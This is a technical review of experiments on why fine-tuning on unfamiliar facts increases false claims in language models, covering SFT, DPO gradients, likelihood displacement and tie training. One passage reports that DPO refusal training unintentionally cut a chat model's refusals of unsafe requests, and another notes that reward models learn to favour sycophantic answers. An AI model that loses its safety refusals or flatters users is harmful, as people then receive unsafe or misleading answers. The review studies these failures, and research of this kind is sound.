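| DPO with own answers rewritten in an encyclopedic style as chosen, and the originals as rejected | The facts | A rise in false claims would show that style is enough to cause harm |
| DPO with retrieval-written answers as chosen, and own answers rewritten in the same style as rejected | The style | A rise in false claims would point to the facts |

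Becker and colleagues ran a version of the SFT control. They built three training sets for Qwen3-4B-Base from OpenAssistant answers whose claims they had tested for consistent recall. Familiar claims made up all of the claims that need stored knowledge in one set, half in another and none in the third. The prompts, training settings, and numbers of ordinary answers (1,777) and refusals (302) were the same for all three. The three models then wrote biographies of 500 people.

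| Familiar share in training | Claims per training answer | Refusals | Correct claims in total | Share of claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

From these figures, the model trained only on familiar claims made about 2,500 false claims in all, compared with about 6,500 for the half-and-half model and 5,700 for the model trained only on unfamiliar claims. The pilot lacked this evidence, which Becker and colleagues could provide because they tested the familiarity of each claim and drew every set from the same human answers. But accuracy was nearly the same for the half-and-half model and the model trained only on unfamiliar claims, so the harm didn't grow steadily with the share of unfamiliar claims. The sets also differed in the number of claims per answer, which Becker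 and colleagues say is the one factor they didn't control.

Much of the improvement came from refusals. The model trained on familiar claims declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, presumably those of more obscure people, so the ones it did write were easier. All three training sets contained the same refusals, but only the fully familiar set matched answers to subjects the model knew and refusals to subjects it didn't. Lin and colleagues trained only on biographies, so their models had no refusals to learn from. The control therefore supports their explanation for SFT but doesn't show how large the effect would have been in their setup.

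Other SFT experiments varied who wrote the training answers or what kind of new knowledge they contained. In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024), a small model gave significantly more wrong answers after training on a larger model's data than after training on its own. It also gave more correct answers and said "I don't know" less often. The researchers had replaced wrong answers in the training data with "I don't know", and the larger model had made fewer mistakes, so its data contained fewer "I don't know" answers. That difference alone could explain the extra errors. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) separates types of new knowledge that earlier studies had mixed together. Its experiments test the effect of content more precisely, but they also use SFT, so they don't test the choice of ranking rule.

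Lin and colleagues ran none of the table's three controls for DPO. *Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations* (2024) reports a test similar to the style-matched controls, using models that take images as well as text. The researchers built preference pairs by replacing parts of answers. In one version they altered only the chosen answer and kept the original as the rejected one, and in another they altered both. Altering both gave DPO a more effective training signal, as one would expect if editing only one answer leaves traces that the model can learn instead of accuracy. The experiment didn't vary whether the facts were familiar, so it supports the worry about style in Lin and colleagues' retrieval pairs but can't show how much of the 18.1-point gap is due to style.

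## Why training on unfamiliar facts leads to false claims

The control run by Becker and colleagues is good evidence that unfamiliar claims in training answers cause errors, but it doesn't explain how training on some subjects changes what a model writes about others. Researchers have proposed two mechanisms: the model learns to guess, or storing new facts damages old ones. The mechanism matters because a habit of guessing calls for different training answers, while damage to stored facts might be avoidable by changing only the training method.

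### Learnt guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the case for learnt guessing in a 2023 talk at Berkeley, and it was still a conjecture when Gekhman and colleagues set out to test it in 2024. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument has four parts:

1. SFT rewards a model for reproducing the target answer, whether or not the model has the knowledge behind it.
2. If the target contains an unfamiliar fact, the model has nothing to base the right answer on. Until it memorises the fact, it can lower the loss only by making specific, plausible answers more probable.
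3. This becomes a habit. The model learns to give a specific answer even when its internal signals mark the subject as unfamiliar.
4. When a user asks about another unfamiliar subject, the model again gives a specific answer, which is usually false.

The first two steps follow from the SFT loss. If the target gives Ada Morland's birth year as 1931, the model gets no credit for writing that the year is unknown, even if that accurately describes its knowledge. The third step is a claim about how training generalises, so it needs evidence. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) provides some. According to Gekhman and colleagues' summary, fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions in the same way as the unfamiliar examples in their training data. A model should therefore invent answers to such questions if it was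 trained on confident answers to them, and admit ignorance if it was trained to do that instead.

These steps don't explain why a model would lose a fact it already had. That would also require the habit of guessing to override knowledge the model could otherwise use.

### Interference between new and old facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, start from those lost facts. They use "hallucination" in a narrow sense, for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Their explanation treats it as a kind of forgetting:

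1. A model keeps its facts in shared parameters, with no separate slot for each.
2. Subjects with similar names have similar internal representations, so the model uses overlapping parts of that store to answer questions about them.
3. Training on a new fact makes its answer more probable for the new subject and, to a lesser extent, for every subject with a similar representation.
4. After enough new facts, a wrong answer overtakes the right one for some of the old subjects.

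In their example, a model learns that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece. This also makes "Greece" a slightly more probable answer for Milan, and many such updates can displace "Italy" as the answer. The argument doesn't assume or imply anything about how the model responds to questions it can't answer.

Kaplan and colleagues also consider a third possibility, that the model runs out of capacity to store facts. If so, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts fairly evenly, regardless of the new subjects' names.

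### Errors rise as the model learns the new facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested when during fine-tuning a model's accuracy falls. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on short questions covering 12 relations, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. The training sets were all the same size, but the share of questions in SLiCK's Unknown category ranged from 0% to 100%. For each set, they compared the model at two points. The first was when it scored best on a development set, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and the second was after 50 passes, when it reproduced every training answer. The test questions covered facts that were not in the training sets, so the model could not learn the answers from fine-tuning.

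The model learnt the Unknown answers much more slowly than the Known ones. At the best stopping point it had learnt most of the Known answers and only a few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown questions from the training set made almost no difference to the result at that point.

The harm appeared after the early stop. With a training set of only Unknown questions, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at that point to 55.8% after 50 passes, while accuracy on new Unknown questions rose from 0.6% to 3.2%. For a model trained just as long on HighlyKnown questions, accuracy on the HighlyKnown test barely changed, going from 98.7% to 98.4%.

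Across all the training sets, a straight line described the relationship well:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown training questions that the model has learnt to answer. The line accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy. If half the set is Unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell by the same amount in the actual run with this mixture, from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 passes. Gekhman and colleagues fitted the line to these same runs, so the agreement isn't an independent check.

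The damage also spread to seven relations that never appeared in training. Learning unfamiliar answers to "Where is X located?" made the model worse at questions such as "Who founded Y?" Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learnt to guess, since the two questions share little except that both ask for a fact. However, the effect on these relations was much smaller, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3, and interference that weakens as questions become less alike would produce the same pattern.

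They also tried replacing every Unknown answer in the half-and-half set with "I don't know". After 50 passes, this model answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 21% of the whole test, compared with 61% for the model trained on the original answers. Correct answers also fell, from 38.8% to about 34%. Learnt guessing predicts the large drop in wrong answers, but interference also predicts less damage, because a model trained on "I don't know" has no new facts to store.

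### Evidence from invented people

Researchers can rarely be sure that a real fact is new to a model. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *How do language models learn facts?* by training small language models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city.

Before any fine-tuning, as soon as the models began to learn facts about the people in their data, they also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people who weren't in it. This is unsurprising, since they had been trained only on complete biographies, which always included a birthplace. They were still less confident about unfamiliar people than about those they had learnt, so some signal of familiarity existed, as the guessing argument requires. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts may therefore strengthen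 a tendency that is already present.

When Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, when it had still learnt very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing old biographies into the training data reduced the final drop in performance, but not the initial one. Fine-tuning only on some of the old people caused no comparable damage.

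This order differs from what Gekhman and colleagues found, which was that the damage increased as the model learnt new facts. Zucchet and colleagues propose that the model starts out confidently wrong about the new people and needs many training steps to correct this, and that those steps corrupt the facts it had already stored. If they are right, stopping training before the model has learnt the new facts won't always prevent the damage.

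*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* used invented people to test which new facts do the most damage. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, about 2,000 of these people through continued pretraining, which is further next-word training on documents. They kept another 1,000 unknown to the model. They then fine-tuned it on questions about birth years, death years, degree subjects and universities. One version of the fine-tuning used only known people. In each of four others, all the questions about one attribute were about unknown people.

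Average accuracy on the affected attribute fell from 54% to 25%, even though the model had been taught about the people in the test. Accuracy on the other attributes fell much less. The overall share of new facts mattered less than whether an attribute had any familiar examples left. A small number of unfamiliar questions about death years did more harm alone than when mixed with familiar ones.

The model's attention to the person's name fell along with accuracy. Attention is how a model draws on earlier words to predict the next one. Adding a penalty that kept the attention layers' output close to its starting point prevented much of the accuracy loss on the affected attribute. A plausible explanation is that an unfamiliar name doesn't help the model predict the answer, so training teaches it to rely on the rest of the question, and it then attends too little to names it does know. This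 would explain how a habit learnt on unfamiliar people could spoil answers about familiar ones, which is the step missing from the guessing argument.

The damage from training on unfamiliar facts could easily be undone. A model trained first on unfamiliar facts and then on known ones, which made up 20% of the training data, came close in accuracy to a model trained only on known facts. Its accuracy also recovered substantially on attributes that the later examples didn't cover. The model can't have relearnt those answers from the later examples, so it must still have had many of them but been unable to use them.

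Training on unfamiliar facts hurt performance more on questions with similar wording than on questions with similar meaning. The training used questions about unfamiliar people, such as whether someone's birth year was odd. Performance fell by an average of 16.6% on questions that reversed the meaning with a small change in wording, such as replacing "odd" with "even". It fell by only 6.7% on questions that kept the meaning but used different words.

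These results conflict with those of Zucchet and colleagues on the role of attention. Attention patterns in their models stayed stable during fine-tuning, and they reproduced the main effects in a tiny network with no attention layers. They conclude that fine-tuning damages the stored facts. Training length may explain some of the difference. The study of attention used three training passes by default, but its model needed 20 to learn most of the new facts. Three passes may have been enough to change the model's attention patterns, but it probably hadn't stored many new facts by then and so may not have overwritten many old ones.

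### City-like names and random identifiers

To test the interference explanation, Kaplan and colleagues first reproduced the basic effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained the model on 8,000 HighlyKnown questions and 8,000 Unknown ones, and tested it on separate HighlyKnown facts. Test accuracy rose to 93% in the first one or two passes through the training data, while the model learnt the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learnt the new facts, and levelled off once it had learnt them. Without the Unknown questions, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, ending 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts.

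In the main experiment, the model was taught which country each of many invented places was in. Some places had city-like names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording, countries and training method were the same for both kinds, and the model learnt all the new facts in every run.

Training on a million facts about city-like names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, the loss was between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. A simple lack of space can't explain the difference, since a million facts about random identifiers should take up as much space as a million about city-like names. Replacing the answers, which were country names, with invented names or codes made almost no difference, so the damage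 depended on the subjects of the facts rather than the answers.

Kaplan and colleagues then varied how closely the city-like names resembled real ones by replacing one or two pieces of each name with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's representations of the new names and those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

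| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rises with similarity at every step, which makes it hard to dismiss the first result as a peculiarity of random identifiers.

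Kaplan and colleagues also see the result as evidence against learnt guessing. All the models answered the same number of questions about unfamiliar places, so a general habit of guessing should have done similar damage in every condition. The argument is good but not conclusive. A random identifier is easy to tell apart from a city's name, so the model could have learnt to guess about identifiers without changing how it responds to cities. A guessing habit would also carry over most easily from the names that cause more interference. The test included only facts the model had known, so it couldn't detect guessing about places the model had never known.

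### The associative-memory formula

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of similarity with a simplified model of memory. Each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, called its key, and each possible answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. The memory is a matrix $W$ that adds up one product for each stored fact, and the score of an answer comes from applying that matrix to the subject's key:

$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

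where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. The model gives the answer with the highest score. If all the keys were at right angles to each other, a question about Milan would retrieve only the fact about Milan. Because they overlap, a little of every other fact comes with it.

Fine-tuning adds new products to the same matrix. One training step on a new fact with subject $j$ and answer $a_j$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

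$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle\;\rho_{jh}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The middle factor measures how strongly the update favours answer $y$, and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor, $\rho_{jh}$, is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of "Greece" for Milan in proportion to the overlap between their keys. Training on an identifier whose key does not overlap with Milan's would not change Milan's scores.

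Many new facts push in different directions, because the new places belong to different countries. The pushes partly cancel out, and what remains grows with the square root of their number. The chance of losing an old fact is roughly

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = M\,\overline{\rho_h^2}$$

where $g$ is a decreasing function, $M$ is the number of new facts, $\overline{\rho_h^2}$ is their average squared overlap with the old subject, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the vectors. The margin $m_h$ is the lead of the right answer over its closest rival before fine-tuning. With overlap held constant, a hundred times as many facts cause ten times the disturbance, and halving every overlap halves it.

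Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly, a result that the main experiment leaves out. It fell by about 21 points on MaybeKnown questions, compared with 13 on HighlyKnown ones over the same period. The margin explains this difference, because a wrong answer can more easily overtake a right answer that has only a small lead.

However, putting the measured similarities directly into the formula gives the wrong prediction. With an average similarity of 0.45, a million random identifiers give an $S_h$ of at least 202,500. For 10,000 city-like names, $S_h$ can't exceed 10,000, because no similarity is greater than 1. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the city-like names. A likely reason is that all of a model's representations have a good deal in common, which raises every similarity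 without making the facts interfere. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative, and it is best used that way. It gives the right order when the number of facts is fixed, but it can't predict how much damage a particular dataset will do.

### Self-distillation and frozen parameters

If interference is the cause, it should be possible to protect old facts without changing the training answers. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation. They trained the model for one pass on known facts alone, so that it learnt the question format, and froze a copy. They then trained on known and unknown facts together with an extra term in the loss:

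$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{copy}}\,\|\,p_\theta\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for each token, $p_\theta$, have moved from those of the copy, $p_{\text{copy}}$. The weight $\lambda$ was 1. Despite its name, self-distillation trains the model on the same answers as ordinary SFT, not on answers the model has written. The copy contributes only its probabilities, much as the reference model does in DPO.

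The table compares this method with others on the mixture of 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts.

| Training method | New facts learnt | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT, known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Penalty on changes to the parameters | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
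| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

With self-distillation, the model fell only about 2 points from its peak and still learnt nearly all the new facts. Limiting how far the parameters move, either with a direct penalty or with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, helped much less. Keeping the probabilities of the most likely answers in place seems to be what matters. In a test with 10,000 city-like names, constraining only the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position reduced forgetting to about 3 points, while constraining 76 random tokens left it at about 10, no better than ordinary SFT.

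The last two rows show what happens when part of the network is frozen. Language models of this kind alternate between attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and hold much of the factual knowledge. Training only the attention layers protected old facts because the model learnt almost no new ones. That is acceptable for teaching a format or style, but not for teaching facts. The figures in the table also conflict with the paper's appendix. According to the appendix, training all the attention layers wasn't enough, and old facts were protected only when a single component within those layers was updated. Anyone using the method on another model should check it first.

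Kaplan and colleagues also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers from a stronger model. Ordinary SFT ended 7.4 points below the highest accuracy on known facts in any run, self-distillation 1.7 points below, and attention-only training 0.9 points below. Measuring from that peak overstates the damage from ordinary SFT, which ended only 2.6 points below the untrained base model. That difference is six of the test's 229 questions, about the size of the standard error.

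The comparison between methods is somewhat more convincing. Self-distillation scored 5.7 points higher than ordinary SFT, a difference of 13 answers. On a separate test of instruction following, self-distillation scored 52.3%, ordinary SFT 50.5%, attention-only training 47.2% and the base model about 39%. Those scores vary by one or two points between runs, so self-distillation did no visible harm, but its lead over ordinary SFT is too small to show an advantage. The evidence for self-distillation on realistic data is promising but comes from one small model.

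### Lost facts and invented ones

A model can make a false claim because it has lost the right answer or because it never had one. Kaplan and colleagues count only lost answers. A biography test counts every false claim, and for obscure people most of these are probably about things the model never knew. The two explanations therefore partly answer different questions, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily count against the other.

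In the known-share experiment by Becker and colleagues, refusals to write a biography almost disappeared once unfamiliar claims made up half or more of the training claims. Interference between facts doesn't predict this change. Training on answers that contain facts the model doesn't have teaches it to answer even when it lacks the facts. Becker and colleagues interpret the effect of SFT the same way, as a reward for answering when uncertain.

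The pattern was weaker in a second test on 500 subjects from fields such as computing, finance and geography. About half of these subjects have no Wikipedia page. As the familiar share went down, refusals fell from 97 to 45 and then 22, while the share of correct claims went from 84.7% to 78.7% and then 79.0%. These subjects were much more familiar to the models than the people in the biographies were, so the effect should be smaller if guessing lowers accuracy mainly on unfamiliar subjects.

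These results don't rule out interference, because Becker and colleagues didn't test which of the false claims concerned facts that the base model could recall before fine-tuning. Short question tests don't rule out guessing either, since a model that answers every question before and after training can't show a fall in refusals. On the current evidence, interference better explains lost facts when the new subjects resemble old ones, and learnt guessing better explains the fall in refusals. We don't yet know how much each contributes to the false claims in an ordinary long answer.

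### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment to separate them has to independently vary the similarity of the new facts and the reward for guessing, and measure lost and invented facts separately. It could start from a model that already refuses some questions about places it doesn't know. The experimenter would teach it 10,000 new places, using city-like names in half of the runs and random identifiers in the rest. Within each half, some runs would also include other unfamiliar names of the same kind with "I don't know" as the answer. The remaining runs would instead include the same number of extra questions about familiar places, to keep the amount of training equal.

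After training, one test would cover known places that weren't in the training data, and another would cover city-like names the model had never seen.

| Change in training | If guessing is the cause | If interference is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" answers added for other unfamiliar names | Fewer invented answers about unseen places | Little change in the number of lost facts |
| City-like names replaced by random identifiers | Invented answers remain common, unless the habit is confined to identifiers | Far fewer lost facts |

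If adding "I don't know" answers also kept models from losing facts they already knew, guessing would have to be part of the reason for that loss. A short final round of training on familiar facts about other subjects would then show whether the lost answers were gone or only harder to retrieve.

A simpler version needs no new training. One could apply Becker and colleagues' recall test to the base model for each fact that their fine-tuned models got wrong in a biography. Errors about facts the base model recalled correctly would count as losses, and the rest as inventions. Comparing the two counts across the three training sets would show which kind of error accounts for the drop in accuracy.

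## What a model learns from the difference between two answers

The experiments on guessing and interference used SFT, with one answer per prompt. In DPO, what the model learns from an answer also depends on the other answer in the pair. For example, a chosen biography full of unfamiliar dates has a different effect when the rejected biography is vague than when it gives different dates. This follows from the gradient of the DPO loss, which sets the direction of each training step.

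### The DPO gradient

Let $m = d_w - d_l$ be the margin, the amount by which training has widened the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers. The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. The reference model is frozen, so $m$ changes only through the policy's own probabilities. The chain rule then gives

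$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient, which pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ weights each pair's contribution. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, falls towards 0 as the margin grows, and rises towards 1 if the rejected answer gains on the chosen one. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model's output could degenerate.

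"Ranks wrongly" refers to how the probabilities of the two answers have changed since the reference model, not to which answer is more probable. All pairs therefore start with the same weight, even those whose chosen answer is far less probable than the rejected one. The loss on such a pair can become small while the chosen answer is still far less probable.

The subtraction in the brackets also cancels the gradients from any opening the two answers share. Suppose the chosen answer is "Ada Morland was born in 1931" and the rejected one is "Ada Morland was born in 1928". The first five words have the same probability in both answers, so their gradients cancel exactly. The pair teaches the model to favour 1931 over 1928, but does not directly push it towards or away from stating a birth year. If the rejected answer is instead "Ada Morland was a botanist", the cancellation stops after "was".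 The step then favours "born in 1931" over "a botanist", so the pair also teaches the model to give exact dates. SFT on the chosen answer would raise the probability of "born in" in both cases.

### A pair in which both answers become less likely

Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training changes the two answers as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen answer | −120 | −125 |
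| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −80 | −100 |
| Margin $m$ | 0 | 15 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.201 |
| Weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ | 0.50 | 0.18 |

This change lowers the loss, even though the chosen answer has become $e^5$, or about 148, times less likely. The rejected answer has become about 485 million times less likely, but it is still about 72 billion times more likely than the chosen one.

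The lost probability moves to other answers, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. For whole answers the amount is negligible. The two together started with a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-35}$, since any particular long text is extremely improbable. Tracking the drop token by token is more useful. If the chosen answer has 100 tokens and the drop is spread evenly, each token has become about 5% less likely. If the whole drop comes from the birth year, a year that had a probability of 0.5 now has 0.003, and nearly half of the probability at that position has moved to other tokens. It could go to a different year, to "about", or to the start of a sentence about something else, and the loss function doesn't specify which.

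### Likelihood displacement

The chosen answer's probability can fall during preference training, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls "likelihood displacement". This must happen because answers share parameters. If the model kept a separate adjustable score for each answer, every step would raise the chosen answer's score, lower the rejected one's and leave the rest unchanged, so the chosen answer's probability would always rise.

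A simplified version of their argument represents each answer by a vector $h$ and scores it by the product of that vector with shared parameters. One DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $h_w - h_l$, which changes the chosen answer's score in proportion to

$$h_w \cdot (h_w - h_l) = \|h_w\|^2 - h_w \cdot h_l$$

This is negative when the overlap between the two answers is greater than the chosen vector's squared length. Take $h_w = (1, 0)$ and $h_l = (2, 1)$. The chosen score falls by 1 and the rejected score by 3, so the margin still widens by 2. The score of an answer with the vector $(-1, 0)$, the opposite of the chosen one, rises by 1. The CHES score, which Razin and colleagues use as a warning, is the formula above with its sign reversed, computed from the model's internal representations summed over each answer's tokens.

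In its simplest experiments, which used one-word answers, "Unintentional Unalignment" shows that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, was trained to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Many of the pairs contrasted two refusals, so making one less likely also made the other less likely, and harmful answers became more likely. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores, which measure how similarly the model represents the two answers, largely prevented this.

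Displacement can be harmless, for example when the probability moves to paraphrases of the chosen answer. But the refusal experiment shows that a model's own answers are not necessarily safe training data, because the model had written both answers in each pair. Two biographies from one model that differ only in a few dates are also a similar pair. Razin and colleagues didn't test factual accuracy, but the same mechanism could shift probability from a correct year to one that appears in neither answer.

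### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, looked at what happens when training pushes down something that was already improbable. A model computes a score for every possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If a small step of size $\eta$ pushes down token $l$, the log-probability of any other token $i$ changes by approximately

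$$\Delta \log p_i \approx \eta\,\Big(p_i + p_l - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

When $p_l$ is tiny, only tokens with a probability above $\sum_j p_j^2$ gain probability. The table applies the formula, and its counterpart for token $l$, to five possible next words with $\eta = 0.1$. Changes are in percentage points.

| Word | Probability | Effect of pushing down word E | Effect of pushing down word A |
|---|---|---|---|
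| A | 60% | +1.05 | −1.41 |
| B | 25% | −0.44 | +1.04 |
| C | 10% | −0.32 | +0.27 |
| D | 4% | −0.15 | +0.08 |
| E | 1% | −0.14 | +0.02 |

Pushing down the rare word E makes the favourite, A, more likely and every other word less likely. Only 0.14 of the 1.05 points A gains come from E, and the rest come from words the training step didn't target. Pushing down A instead spreads its probability over all the alternatives.

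Where both answers continue the same text, training also raises the probability of the chosen answer's next word, which offsets the squeeze. Once the answers diverge, each later word of the rejected answer follows text that the chosen answer doesn't contain, so nothing offsets the squeeze there. Because the model uses the same parameters for other texts, the effect can then spread to them.

Ren and Sutherland tested this on small Pythia and Qwen models, tracking the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text. During DPO, all of these probabilities eventually fell, even those of the chosen answers, while the answers that were already most likely became more likely. Their remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers first, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable when DPO begins. This improved the final models, but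 it would be risky for factual training because the model would first learn to produce the false claims in the rejected answers.

Rejected answers from another model are the most likely to cause squeezing, because the model in training would rarely write them. Rejected answers that the model wrote itself start out probable, but they become improbable during training if the dataset is fixed. In the numerical example, the rejected answer ends up 485 million times less likely, and pushing it down further becomes more like the case of word E. The falling weight limits the damage but doesn't prevent it entirely.

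Squeezing raises the probability of whatever answer the model is already most likely to give, true or false. If that answer is false, such as the 27% figure for dark matter, the model would tend to give it more often.

### Length, tone and density of detail

Both effects concern single pairs, but over a whole dataset the model learns whatever regularly separates chosen from rejected answers. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes each answer by a list of features. Some determine how good the answer is, while spurious features, typically length, politeness and formatting, only happen to occur with good answers in the training data. Every pair has the same weight at the start, so the first training step moves the model in proportion to the average difference in features between chosen and rejected answers. If chosen answers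 average two more dates than rejected ones, the first step already moves the model towards answers with more dates, whether or not the dates are correct.

The preference can also persist. For one quality feature and one spurious feature, let $q$ and $s$ be the differences between the chosen and rejected answers in a pair. While margins are small, Moya and colleagues' solution for the final weight on the spurious feature reduces to

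$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s] - \mathbb{E}[qs]\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{\mathbb{E}[q^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s^2] - \mathbb{E}[qs]^2}$$

The weight is zero only if the two products in the numerator are equal. It can differ from zero even when the feature is equally common on both sides ($\mathbb{E}[s] = 0$), if the feature varies with quality. All the terms are averages over the population the pairs come from. Collecting more pairs of the same kind makes the estimates of these averages more precise but doesn't change the averages themselves, so it can't remove the shortcut.

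Moya and colleagues showed this by training a language model to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while building age, lobby size and three other attributes merely correlated with the right choice. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on data similar to its training data, but only 74% when they removed the correlation and 64% when they reversed it.

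RLHF has the same problem as DPO. Its reward models also learn to give high scores to wordy, agreeable or sycophantic answers, as *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* describes.

### Tie training

Moya and colleagues' remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in their spurious features, and labels one of each pair as chosen at random. Since either label is equally likely, the average loss on a tie is

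$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m) + \log\sigma(-\beta m)\big]$$

which is lowest when $m = 0$. A model that has widened the margin on a tie to 15 has an average loss of 0.951, compared with 0.693 for a model that treats both answers alike. The only way to reduce the loss is to stop responding to the features that differ. In the simplest version of the theory, if a quarter of the pairs are ties, and the spurious features vary five times as much in them as in ordinary pairs, the spurious weight shrinks to at most 37.5% of its former size.

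On the hotel task, accuracy rose from 64% to 87% on data with the correlation reversed, and stayed at 92% on data like the training set. In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) found that some ties help much more than others. The trained model learns nothing from a tie on which its margin is already zero, so they picked the ties with the largest margins in either direction. On a harder version of the hotel task, with the correlation reversed, 500 ties picked this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones.

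These are artificial tasks in which the experimenter knows what makes a hotel good. For factual training, a tie could be two biographies that make the same claims, one in plain prose and the other in encyclopedic style. Ties between answers with different amounts of detail would be harder to build, because adding a claim usually changes the quality of the answer. Somebody also has to judge whether the two answers are equally good, and commenters on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* agreed that the method can't correct errors in that judgement. If the judge wrongly treats a confident guess as equal to an honest omission, tie training teaches the model to be indifferent between them.

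### Pairs with one source on each side

The extreme case is a dataset in which one source always writes the chosen answer and another the rejected one, as in the *FLAME* retrieval pairs. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a habit of one source then predicts the label. Suppose a feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen source's answers and $p_r$ of the rejected source's, and the sources write independently. Someone who sees only that feature can identify the chosen answer with accuracy

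$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the chosen source uses bullet points in 80% of answers and the other in 30%, a model can identify the chosen answer 75% of the time from bullet points alone. Even when two sources use headings about equally often overall, one may use more in mathematics and fewer in programming, and a model can learn both patterns because it sees the prompt.

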